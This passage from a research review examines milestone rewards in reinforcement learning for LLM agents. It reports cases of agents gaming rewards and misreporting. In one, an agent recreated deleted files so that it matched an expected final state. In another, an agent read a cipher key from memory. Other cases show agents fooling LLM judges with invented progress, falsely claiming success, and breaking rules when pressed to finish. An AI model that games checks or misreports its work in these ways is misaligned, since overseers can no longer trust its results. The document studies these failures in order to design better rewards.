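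The trained agent's behaviour fits this incentive. With a limit of 150 steps, its attempts most often lasted 120 to 140, while the version before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. Success rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. The agent spent many of the extra steps running commands and editing code, so it wasn't simply waiting.

But some of the steps were probably unnecessary. The researchers later gave the agent better tools for searching code and trained it on new expert examples. This version solved 61.0% of the tasks in an average of 92 steps, down from 111. A small penalty per step might have had a similar effect, but it would have brought back the incentive to stop too early.

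### A penalty for giving up

*SWE-Ladder* (2026), which also trains agents to repair software, halves the reward when an agent runs out of budget. It also applies a penalty of 0.2 when an agent stops by itself, but only if the repair fails and the agent has not successfully edited a file.

| How the attempt ends | Reward if the tests pass | Reward if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after a successful edit | 1 | 0 |
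| The agent stops without a successful edit | 1 | −0.2 |
| The attempt runs out of budget | 0.5 | 0 |

This penalty discourages an agent from giving up before it has tried anything, but it's easy to avoid. In the shop, adding a comment to the tax code would count as an edit, and rereading files until the steps run out would also avoid the penalty. An agent that can't find the fault therefore earns more from a pointless edit or from idling than from stopping and admitting that it has no repair.

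Like partial credit, the penalty matters most when every attempt in a group fails. If three of four attempts earn 0 and the fourth earns −0.2, *SWE-Ladder*'s version of GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each and the fourth −1.5. The three unpenalized attempts become more likely, whether they seriously tried to make a repair or did nothing until the cutoff. As with milestone credits under standard GRPO, making the penalty smaller would not change these advantages.

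A small model trained with GRPO and this reward did run out of budget more often. It finished 36.0% of its attempts within the limit, down from 84.2% before training, and its average number of steps rose from 26.5 to 82.9. Its success rate rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

The penalty alone probably doesn't explain this. The average training reward fell from 0.236 to 0.055, so the longer attempts were not a good way to earn reward. *SWE-Ladder*'s own method kept the stopping rule but added guidance from a copy of the model that could see parts of the correct repair. The agent trained this way finished 98.6% of its attempts, averaging 19.3 steps. Each result comes from a single training run.

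Another possible cause is how GRPO treats long attempts. In *SWE-Ladder*, it averages the update over all the tokens, or pieces of text, that the agent wrote, so a failed attempt that is twice as long is penalised half as much per token. *SWE-Master* divides by a fixed number instead, to avoid favouring short correct attempts and long wrong ones. In the *SWE-Ladder* run, attempts roughly doubled in length, from about 8,300 tokens to 16,700. Repeating the run with a fixed divisor would show whether the averaging contributed.

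### Taking away the choice to stop

Developers can also change when an agent stops by modifying its harness instead of training the agent. The harness is the program that runs the agent, and it determines what counts as stopping. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that harnesses routinely leave the decision to some signal from the model. In some, an attempt ends as soon as the model writes a message without calling a tool, so an agent could end its task by accident just by describing what it plans to do next.

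*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) includes an early test of removing agents' choice to stop. Agents had up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of each of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, saying either that the work was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then ran three of the models with no way to end the attempt and with instructions to work in small steps.

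| Model | Score when it could stop early | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The two OpenAI models improved a lot, but the new instructions may account for some of the gain. The instructions may also explain why Claude did worse, since it had rarely stopped early before. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop without changing the instructions.

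The researchers graded o1's work on four of the papers at intervals over 36 hours and found that its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

*EdgeBench* (2026) blocked early exits by default in its 12-hour tasks and tested two additions. In one, the agent set itself a goal and marked it complete only after validating the work. The other repeatedly started a new agent on the same files, with a progress file that included the grader's feedback. GPT-5.5 scored 42.6 without either addition, 43.1 with the goal and 43.4 with the restarts. The older GPT-5.4 scored 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), asking agents to continue each time they stopped also raised average results on security tasks.

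An agent that has to continue still needs to know what work remains. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes projects that take several sessions, where the agent starts each session with no memory of the last. Late in a project, the agent in a new session would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a detailed list of everything the finished product must do. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a response. Each entry included steps for testing the feature and was initially marked as failing. A later session could then see how much was missing, even if the existing work looked impressive.

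The feature list helps only if its marks are accurate. An agent that updates the list itself could mark a feature as working without testing it, or delete the entry. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Anthropic's method, the model was less likely to tamper with the list when it was written in JSON, a structured data format, than in ordinary formatted text. A separate evaluator can also check the marks.

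Some remedies become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it neared what it believed was the limit on how much text it could handle. Summarising the earlier text was not enough to prevent this, so the developers restarted the work in a fresh session with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so they dropped the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that developers should keep questioning their assumptions about what a model can't do.

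### The cost of making an agent continue

Sometimes an agent should stop before its task is finished. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to send a payment, but company procedure requires two signatures and the payment tool shows only one. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent should do what it can, then stop and report.

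The researchers ran 12 openly available models with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to complete the task and up to six automatic messages sending the agents back to work when they stopped short. Under pressure, the share of attempts that broke the rule rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in a company document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. The median number of tool calls per attempt rose from 22 to 41.

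The agents had usually read the rule they broke. In a sample of attempts that broke a document's rule only under pressure, 89% of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before breaking it.

The automatic messages account for at most half of the added violations, because the other half happened before any message arrived. A notice without an instruction to continue made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. The instruction to finish therefore seems to cause more violations than the interruption. Lee and colleagues designed every scenario so that finishing required a violation, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

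Agents may also make unnecessary changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports for code that already contained the fix. The agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they were free to stop. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases, but in only 36.5% when instructed to edit it.

The researchers suspect this comes from training mostly on tasks that require a change. *SWE-Ladder*'s penalty could reinforce the same habit. The penalty would not apply to code that already works, because the tests would pass without an edit. But an agent trained only on tasks that need a repair would never learn this.

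Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. With this instruction, GPT-5.4 mini left working code alone in 88.5% of cases. They also tried the instruction on 150 bugs for which the code contained only a faulty or partial fix. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left that code unchanged in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3% with the plain bug report, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 81.3%, up from 70.7%. The instruction did no clear harm on ordinary bugs, where the code contained no earlier fix.

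*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in multi-stage data analysis tasks, where an agent should stop if an earlier stage has failed a requirement for continuing. The researchers told agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task and that continuing wrongly would earn nothing. GPT-6 Astra then stopped in 79% of the cases where it should have, up from 23%, but it continued in 67% of the cases where it should have, down from 82%.

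Whether that is an improvement depends on the tasks. If a share s of them should end early, the instruction gains 56 percentage points on those and loses 15 on the rest, so it helps overall when

56s > 15(1 − s), that is, when s is above about 21%.

Most agents needed more than permission. With the same instruction, 12 of the 13 agents tested still stopped correctly less than half the time.

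## How can an agent reach a milestone without solving the subtask?

Most milestone checks test for something that a program can recognise and that usually comes with a solution. They rarely test directly whether the agent has solved the subtask. In the online shop, the check required a new failing test, but a misspelt name can also make a test fail.

Milestone checks can test four kinds of thing, and an agent can produce each of them without solving the subtask.

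| What the check tests | Example in the shop | How it can pass without the subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The agent edited a file and ran the tests | Any edit and any test run will do |
| Procedure | The agent searched the code before naming the faulty function | The agent searches, ignores the results and guesses |
| Final state | A new test exists and fails | The test fails because of a misspelt name |
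| Report or judgement | A second model finds the agent's explanation convincing | The explanation is plausible but wrong |

A check can work well when the designer tries it out and become unreliable during training. Suppose that before training, the agent reproduces the double tax in 40% of attempts and passes the check every time it does. In the other 60% of attempts, it passes by accident one time in twenty. The share of passes that are genuine is then

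0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 93%.

Training rewards the accidental passes as much as the genuine ones. Suppose the agent learns to pass in half of the attempts where it doesn't reproduce the fault, and gets no better at reproducing it. The genuine share falls to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 57%.

Meanwhile, the share of attempts that reach the milestone rises from 43% to 70%, which looks like progress. The problem is worst on tasks too hard for the agent, because GRPO then has only accidental passes to reinforce.

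### Credit for activity

Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in complete software projects, using about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. The first run rewarded the model only for passing tests. Almost every attempt failed, and within about 30 training steps the model's outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

Later runs added partial credit for signs of work, such as editing a file, running commands and producing a diff (a record of code changes). This gave failed attempts different scores. With that and further changes to the training settings, the last run stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model fixed essentially no more bugs than it had at the start.

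Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded activity instead of repair, so the model learned to make more edits, run more tests and produce more diffs without fixing anything.

The figures support only part of this. If the model had learned to collect more credit for activity, its average reward should have risen, but it was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and the highest rewards came from the same tasks as before. Verma doesn't report how many edits or commands the model made. It may already have been earning most of the activity credit by step 16, since any serious attempt at a repair involves editing files and running commands. In that case, the credit was easy to earn without a repair, but training didn't make the model noticeably better at earning it.

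Verma also offers a competing explanation, that the task was too hard for a 14-billion-parameter model under these conditions. To fix a bug in a full project, the model had to find the fault among many files and then make several correct edits. It succeeded too rarely for reinforcement learning to make it reliable, and 280 tasks gave it little variety to learn from. Verma limits this claim to this setup, because models of this size do well on easier coding tasks and on tasks with more frequent feedback.

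Both diagnoses could be right. Training the same model on easier bugs with the same activity credit could separate them. If the model learned to repair those bugs, difficulty was probably the main obstacle in the original run. If it made more edits and ran more commands without repairing more bugs, the credit would be the more likely cause.

### Following a procedure for show

A procedural check tests whether the agent used a required method, such as searching for evidence before answering. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied tool-call hacking, their term for when research agents make the required searches but don't use what they find. Wang, Tian and colleagues list it as a prominent form of reward hacking in agents.

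The usual reward for training such an agent is

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer,

where R_format is for correctly written tool calls and messages, R_answer is for a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither part depends on whether the agent used its search results, so a correct guess still earns the full reward.

Ma and colleagues consider only tools that retrieve information. When an agent runs a calculation, the output often goes straight into the answer, so errors tend to be visible. But a search result influences the answer through the agent's reasoning, and an observer can't easily tell whether the result had any effect.

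Their way of finding out is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's judgement of it changes. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and list the documents it relied on. The researchers then replace the text of those documents with text about something else. Let q be the probability that the agent calls the original results helpful, and q′ the probability after the change. The agent's score is

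q − q′.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6, which suggests the agent was relying on the documents. If it falls only to 0.88, the score is 0.02, and the agent would have called almost anything helpful. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the researchers instead insert an invented passage that looks relevant. The score is q′ − q in this case, because an agent that reads its results should become more likely to call them helpful.

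Ma and colleagues trained their agent with this score as part of the reward. They don't report the score for agents trained with the usual reward, so the evidence about those agents is less direct. Some of it comes from DeepResearcher, an existing research agent that they retrained with a larger set of tools. After retraining, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches, and only 3.2% opened a web page. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign of tool-call hacking, but it could also mean that the short extracts in the search results were often enough to answer the question.

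More telling evidence came when the researchers replaced the contents of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it was looking for and went on to the next step. The agent trained to use evidence noted that the result contained nothing relevant and tried another tool. The paper describes this difference as consistent across questions but gives only one example and no rate.

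On seven sets of questions, the agent trained to use evidence scored between 4.2 and 10.6 percentage points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher, with a language model grading the answers. Better use of search results may explain the gain, but the new agent had also first learned from examples written by GPT-5, and its reward also covered correct citations and answers that matched the cited documents. The GPT-5 examples can't explain the gain by themselves, because a model trained only on them scored lower than DeepResearcher on every set.

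More recent agents do respond to evidence, but not reliably. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, on 43 cases in which they had to look up records before deciding whether to act. When the researchers withheld a decisive record, the agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the attempts they completed.

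In 65 of the 66 attempts where an agent acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied it. A check for that call alone would have passed those 65 attempts, so a tool call is a poor sign that a decision is based on evidence. The experiment didn't train the agents or reward the calls, so it doesn't show that they called the tool to get credit.

Some empty procedures are easier to catch. *Lean4AgenticRL* tries to stop agents from rerunning a test just to appear persistent by deducting a point for steps that match patterns such as consecutive repetition or commands that do nothing. These rules would miss a search whose results the agent ignores, because it looks like an ordinary search.

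### Producing the right final state

Many recent benchmarks test the result of the agent's work instead of its actions. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a program runs at the end of each attempt and scores several subtasks from 0 to 1. With weights wₖ and subtask scores rₖ, the total is

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).

The program might check whether all unit tests pass or whether a service responds at the expected network address. Pointless edits and searches then earn no reward. But such a check tests the state at only one moment, and that state may not last or may have been reached in the wrong way. For example, a service that returned an empty page would satisfy a check that tested only for a response.

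In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) studied repairs that didn't last. For each of 20 tasks, they introduced faults into a running application, such as a workplace chat service, and gave an agent an hour to repair it. After the agent finished, hidden checks measured whether the application worked under continuing traffic and whether the repair held when the affected service was restarted or the fault was triggered again.

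Of 3,000 attempts by ten models, 1,948 failed. In 782 of these failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the problem solved but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. For example, an agent might change a setting in a running program but not in the file the program reads when it starts. A check run only when the agent declared the problem solved would have missed this weakness, though it might still have rejected some of the 782 attempts for other faults.

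Most of these temporary repairs were probably mistakes rather than deliberate exploits. Fu, Drabla and colleagues list intentionally using a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix as an example of exploiting the checks, but they don't count how often it happened. Four language models judged 2,272 of the attempts for reward hacking of any kind. Depending on the judge, between 0% and 3.2% were classed as clear exploits, whereas 26% of all 3,000 attempts failed with a repair that didn't last. The judges' figures are uncertain, though, since one judge rated 15% of the attempts as at least suspicious and another rated 68% that way.

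Another experiment shows how a temporary state can mislead an honest agent. The researchers changed one task so that an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent also had to report whether it had resolved the fault, and part of the grading accepted "resolved" as correct without checking. The agent falsely reported success in 11 of 17 attempts. Each time, it had tested the database in the brief interval before the fault returned, and the test had passed.

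All 11 attempts failed the hidden checks. The agent had apparently believed its own test, but if the report alone had been a milestone, every attempt would have earned credit for a repair that didn't exist. Training would then have reinforced testing once and stopping.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *TMAX* in which the agent was clearly trying to satisfy the check. They had trained a 9-billion-parameter model to work by typing commands on a computer. One test task was to sort financial documents and copy values from the invoices into a table. The agent accidentally deleted the original documents, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the table by hand, using the values it believed were correct.

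The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it couldn't complete the task properly without the originals, and decided to create the correct final state by hand because "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The attempt scored 0, so it shows that an agent may try to imitate a finished task, but not that doing so raises its score.

This was one of two clear cases that Ivison and colleagues found in what they call a light check of their results. In the other, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory. It called this cheating in its reasoning, submitted the work anyway and also scored 0. The researchers don't report a similar check of the model before training, so it is unclear whether training taught it to do this.

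At first, the training tasks they generated gave agents many chances to learn such shortcuts. A language model reviewed 14,601 of the tasks and judged that 76.4% let an agent pass the final check without fully completing the task. In another 10.9%, the agent could find the answer or the tests. They had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest.

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
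|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Before the repairs | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| After the repairs | 65.6% | 29.6% |

Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because the model relied less on shortcuts. But they didn't count shortcuts in either training run, and the repairs also removed leaked answers and contradictory instructions. The difference on the second benchmark is about as large as its statistical error. The table shows more clearly that training on flawed checks can still help. Most of the improvement over the original model came before the repairs, so a rising test score doesn't mean the checks are sound.

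### Convincing a grader

Some subtasks produce nothing that a simple program can test. If the shop's agent has to explain what caused the double tax, the designer may need a language model to judge the explanation, and that model may rely on what the agent says about its own work.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how far such statements can mislead a judge. The researchers took 800 attempts at web tasks and rewrote only the agent's stated reasoning, leaving its actions and the websites' responses unchanged, so failed attempts were still failures. The rewriting raised the rate at which judges wrongly accepted failed attempts by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled judges more than changes in style did. More careful instructions and more computing time for the judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

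Judges may even favour a false report over an honest one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used 25 combinations of judge and instructions to compare failed attempts in which the agent claimed success with failed attempts in which it admitted failure. In random pairs with one attempt of each kind, the judges rated the honest one as more likely to have failed about 70% to 82% of the time. An agent in the shop that can't find the cause of the double tax would therefore tend to score better by inventing a cause than by admitting it hadn't found one.

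In both studies, researchers measured the judges but didn't train agents to please them. There is some evidence that such training teaches models to fool the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who rewarded models for meeting a list of criteria, as judged by a language model. The models learned to add long evaluations of their own work, which fooled the judge.

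An agent has even more reason to invent a result when the subtask is impossible. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the training of Occamy-1.0, an agent for office work such as updating customer records. Some of the automatically generated training tasks were impossible for the agent, such as those that required it to interpret images through an outside service that wasn't available. The agent couldn't produce the result honestly, but it could still earn credit by inventing a plausible one.

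The Accio Team audited 4,352 complete trajectories for reward hacking. Programs first searched for warning signs, such as a high reward after very little work. The team then had each trajectory reviewed in the context of its task, and every suspicious one reviewed again. It checked the most serious cases against the agent's tool calls, and confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

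The audit confirmed four cases, about 0.1% of the trajectories, all in attempts at the same task. The team concludes that, for a model of this size, reward hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and weaknesses in the evaluation, not from the model strategically deceiving its graders.

The audit probably doesn't show how often agents earned credit for things they made up, because the team doesn't count ordinary errors as reward hacking unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation. If an agent described an image it had never seen, without intending to mislead anyone, and was rewarded for it, training would reinforce the invention, but the agent might not appear among the four cases.

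All four cases came from one task, but this is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem, because a scheming model would also need a flaw to exploit, so its successes would also cluster in faulty tasks. The team's practical conclusion is easier to support, since removing that one task would have removed every confirmed case.

Faulty tasks can be hard to find because a shortcut makes them look solvable. Developers often select training tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which should exclude impossible tasks. But the Accio Team describes a task that required a broken tool, which an agent could still pass by reading the underlying database directly. If one attempt in 16 does this, the task looks difficult but possible, so developers keep it and training makes the shortcut more common. The team therefore restricts the agent's access and audits its actions during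 task selection as well as training.

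## Which milestone rewards are hard to game?

A milestone reward is hard to game if an agent can't earn more from the milestones than from finishing the task. Recent designs try to ensure this in several ways, but their papers mostly report how many tasks the agent completed. An agent can complete more tasks while gaming its milestones more often, so a higher success rate doesn't show that gaming has fallen.

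### Extra credit only for correct answers

The search agent that Verma trained on a sum of five rewards could earn points for a well-supported answer even when the answer was wrong. Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the loophole, and changed the formula instead. Let F be the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Let B be the total of the other four parts, a reward for support from the retrieved passages minus three penalties on the agent's tool calls. The new reward is

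R = F + F × σ(F) × B, where σ(F) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)).

The factor F × σ(F) works as a gate. It is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct answer. If full support from the passages is worth 0.5 and there are no penalties, a wrong answer with full support earns 0.5 under the old sum and 0 with the gate. With the gate, a correct answer earns 1 without support and 1.37 with full support.

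The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent whose answer has no overlap with the correct one earns 0 whether it searched once or 50 times. The designer has to limit the total penalty, because a large one would make a correct answer worth less than a wrong one. If B is −1.4, for example, a correct answer earns about −0.02.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but gives little evidence for this. The ablation table, which covers runs with parts of the method removed, describes the run without the gate as surviving but worse, and gives no scores. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, put its average accuracy at about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the difference. The agent without the gate had reached 26.8%, between those two figures, before its accuracy fell.

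### When almost every attempt fails

Verma objects that designers add milestones because success is rare, and the gate makes milestone credit just as rare by tying it to success. The gate could work for the search agent because many answers partly overlapped with the correct one. In the online shop, a repair either passes the final check or fails it, so the agent would again learn nothing from a group of failed attempts.

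Verma proposes applying different rewards under different conditions. Penalties for malformed calls, unsafe actions and loops apply to every attempt. Credit for progress applies when a check of the task's state confirms it, for instance that a web form contains the right values, not merely that the agent clicked on it. Rewards for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress. This is a design rule, not an experimental result, and an agent could still earn some credit without finishing the task, for example by filling in the form correctly and never submitting it.

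Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give failed attempts some credit but keep it below the reward for any success. They train agents to fix software bugs. After several attempts at the same bug, the model in training compares the failed ones in pairs and picks the one that made more useful progress. It sees the agent's actions and a reference repair, which the agent could not see while it worked. The comparisons give each failed attempt a score q between −1 and 1, and the reward is

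R = 1 if the repair passes,

R = 0.15q if it fails.

The scores of the failed attempts in each group add up to zero, so the average reward equals the share of attempts that pass. A policy that never succeeds therefore averages 0 however promising its failures look, whereas under *Tev*'s partial credit it may not.

Training still reinforces the failures that the judge ranks highest. When every attempt in a group fails, standard GRPO also cancels the 0.15 limit by dividing by the spread of the rewards. An agent could therefore learn to make its failures look better than they are, especially because the judge is a copy of the agent.

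For a 14-billion-parameter model, success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bug reports, rose from 32.1% with pass-or-fail rewards to 34.7% with the extra rewards designed by Wu and colleagues. Random extra rewards in the same range did not reproduce the gains. The agent's repetition barely changed, with duplicate commands making up 20.9% of all commands under pass-or-fail rewards and 20.8% under Wu and colleagues' rewards.

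### Milestones copied from successful attempts

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate phone apps from screenshots. Its method, ADMIRE, has a language model list the key steps in a successful attempt, such as clicking the search button. If the agent later finds a better route, the model revises the list.

At each step, a program compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone on the list. If the two texts are similar enough, the agent earns credit and the program moves to the milestone after it. The agent can therefore earn credit for each milestone only once, and only in order.

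In a successful attempt, ADMIRE gives extra credit only to the steps that hit a milestone, so detours earn none. In a failed attempt that reached k of K milestones, it gives every step k/K, plus a bonus for the steps that hit a milestone. The weight of all this credit shrinks during training, so the reward for the final result increasingly dominates.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ADMIRE completed 44.0% of the phone tasks in the AndroidWorld test set. It completed 39.7% when trained on the final result alone and 36.2% when trained on a process reward. On the hardest tasks, the model trained with ADMIRE succeeded 19.0% of the time, while training on the final result alone lowered success from 14.3% to 9.5%.

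Credit for failed attempts seems to matter most. Of the changes that Zheng and colleagues tested, removing the k/K term from failed attempts lowered performance the most, and adding it to successful ones also lowered performance. Credit for failed attempts only partly answers the objection about scarce success, because ADMIRE needs one success before it can write a list of milestones. It therefore gives no milestone credit on a task that the agent has never solved. The list can also preserve a trick, because if an attempt passed the final check without doing the work, its steps would become the milestones for later attempts.

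The k/K term also rewards idle steps as much as useful ones, which is another weakness. Suppose every attempt in a group fails. One agent reaches two of four milestones and then looks at the same screen 20 times, while another reaches one milestone and stops. Leaving the bonuses aside, each step of the first attempt gets 0.5 and each step of the second gets 0.25. ADMIRE compares individual steps across the group, so the 20 idle steps score above average and become more likely. Readers can't tell from the reported success rates whether this happened in training.

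The milestones may also be easy to fake, because the program checks the agent's action but not its effect. A click on the search button would count even if the agent searched for the wrong thing.

### Paying for a change in progress

Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained their Gemma 3 web agent with MiRA, a method that rewards changes in estimated progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent has completed. A second model, the potential critic, learns to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 using data from successful attempts. The critic's training target rises in a straight line between subgoals. If a task has three subgoals and the agent completes the first at step 2 and the second at step 4, the target at step 3 is halfway between 1/3 and 2/3, or 0.5.

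If P(s) is the critic's estimate in state s, a step from s to s′ earns

α × [P(s′) − P(s)]

in addition to the reward for success, where α sets the size of the credit. The agent loses credit when its estimated progress falls, so going back and forth gains almost nothing. Without discounting, the credit for a whole attempt can't exceed α, however long it lasts.

This resembles potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but MiRA doesn't meet all of the conditions for that result. Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that their approach departs from the classical theory. They also write that the critic does not bias the best policy away from completing the task, although their formulas don't guarantee this.

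One small departure from the classical formula is that MiRA doesn't multiply P(s′) by the discount factor γ, although training discounts later rewards. An agent that takes a step forward and then a step back therefore gains a surplus of 1 − γ times the credit for the forward step, or 1% of that credit if γ is 0.99.

The end of the attempt matters more, because MiRA doesn't set the potential to zero when the agent stops. An agent that starts at 0 and stops at an estimated progress of 0.8 keeps 0.8α in reward, even if the critic overrated its progress.

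A further departure comes from how MiRA judges individual steps. It uses a separate value critic, V, to estimate the chance of success from each state. Ignoring discounting, part of the advantage of a step is

r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)] + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the task's own reward. If V had learned from the total reward including the shaping, it would contain the term −αP(s), and all the shaping terms in this expression would cancel. MiRA trains V only on final success, so they remain. A step that raises estimated progress without improving the chance of success therefore becomes more likely. This gives the agent guidance in attempts that fail, but it also gives it a reason to satisfy the critic.

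The subgoals are good but imperfect signs of success. In a validation set, 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal also completed the task. Only 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal, so a reward that required all of them would have penalised many valid routes.

Gemma 3 had a success rate of 43.0% when trained with MiRA and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier method without milestone rewards. Its failures also shifted from getting stuck to ending with a wrong result. This shift would be expected if credit cancels out over a loop but remains when the agent stops early, though the reward for successful endings could also explain it.

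### Comparing attempts between milestones

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so it can discourage good early steps when a later one fails. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEACON, a method that avoids this by dividing each attempt into segments that end at milestones. BEACON detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as picking up an object in ALFWorld.

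If an attempt reaches a milestone at step m, each step t in the segment leading up to it earns

r = 0.95^(m − t).

The step that reaches the milestone gets a reward of 1, the step before it gets 0.95, and so on back to the previous milestone. Steps after the last milestone get nothing. BEACON compares each step's reward with the average for that segment among the attempts that reached the same milestone. It adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends only on the final result.

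Suppose one attempt reaches a milestone in four steps and another takes 20. Steps in the quick attempt earn 0.93 on average and steps in the slow one earn 0.64, so training compares each step with the average of the two, 0.78. All four steps of the quick attempt earn more than that, but only the last five of the slow attempt do, so training discourages its first 15. Training therefore favors a direct route to the milestone over idling or circling on the way.

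The comparison includes only attempts that reached the milestone, so it rewards reaching it faster rather than reaching it at all. In one experiment, the researchers gave every step in a completed segment the same reward. Under their formula, each step's reward then equals the average, so the comparison has no effect. Success on ALFWorld was 71.8%, close to the 72.8% for ordinary GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success was 64.1%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary GRPO, and the formula doesn't explain this gap.

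A reward for speed can favour faked milestones, because faking one often takes fewer steps than reaching it honestly. It could also reward loops if the detector counted the same milestone twice. An agent that put an object down and picked it up again would then complete a segment in two steps, with an average reward of 0.975. BEACON's formulas number the milestones in the order the agent reaches them, so this segment could score higher than another agent's four steps of real work. The designer has to make sure that repeated milestones don't count.

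A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks. On the longest tasks, it completed 92.9%, compared with 53.5% under GRPO. Wang, Yan and colleagues also tracked attempts that reached at least one milestone and then failed. Late in training, these made up 39% of attempts under GRPO and 13% under BEACON. An agent that collected milestones instead of finishing would have raised this share, so the low share under BEACON is indirect evidence against widespread gaming.

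The agent also needed the reward for the final result. Without it, success on ALFWorld dropped to 23.4%, far below GRPO's, though it was still 67.9% on WebShop. The researchers explain that in ALFWorld, segment credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone and then lead to failure. They report only success rates for this ablation, so it's unclear whether the agent reached more milestones. But even with the final reward, the same risk exists in any group where every attempt fails, because the final results are then equal and the segment comparison is the only training signal.

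*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds milestones without a detector. It merges the attempts at a task into a map of the states the agent visited. States in successful attempts are candidate milestones. States that appear only in failed attempts are candidate traps if several attempts reached them or one attempt returned to them. The more often failed attempts return to a state, the higher its trap score.

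MileGPO gives credit for a step towards a milestone and deducts some for a step towards a trap, but it doesn't penalise a step away from a milestone. Qian and colleagues state that this is not the kind of shaping that preserves the best policy. On its own, the rule resembles the one that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. However, MileGPO doesn't add these credits up over an attempt. It compares each action with others from the same state, so stepping back from a milestone is compared with moving on towards the goal.

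If every attempt fails, the map contains no milestones, and the trap score depends only on return visits. The agent then learns to avoid places where it went in circles, but it doesn't learn which failed attempt got furthest.

MileGPO, which adds milestones to GraphGPO, completed 94.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with GraphGPO's 91.5%. When the researchers gave all milestones and traps equal weight, success fell to 89.7%, lower than with no milestones or traps. This suggests that passing through a state on the way to success is weak evidence that the state mattered. Like ADMIRE's results, these success rates don't show whether agents looped less.

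### Penalties for repeated and empty steps

*Lean4AgenticRL* rewards coding and terminal agents at three levels: the final result, each stage and each step. The agent first writes a plan. Another model turns the plan into stages, such as reproducing a bug, and attaches conditions that must hold at the end of each. Programs check some of these conditions and a language model judges the rest. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, combines the answers, but it can't correct a wrong judgement.

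The final result α and the result β of each stage are each either 1 or −1. A step earns α + 0.5β if the attempt passes the final check and α + 0.2β if it fails. A step that breaks one of the rules against empty activity earns −1, or its usual reward if that is lower.

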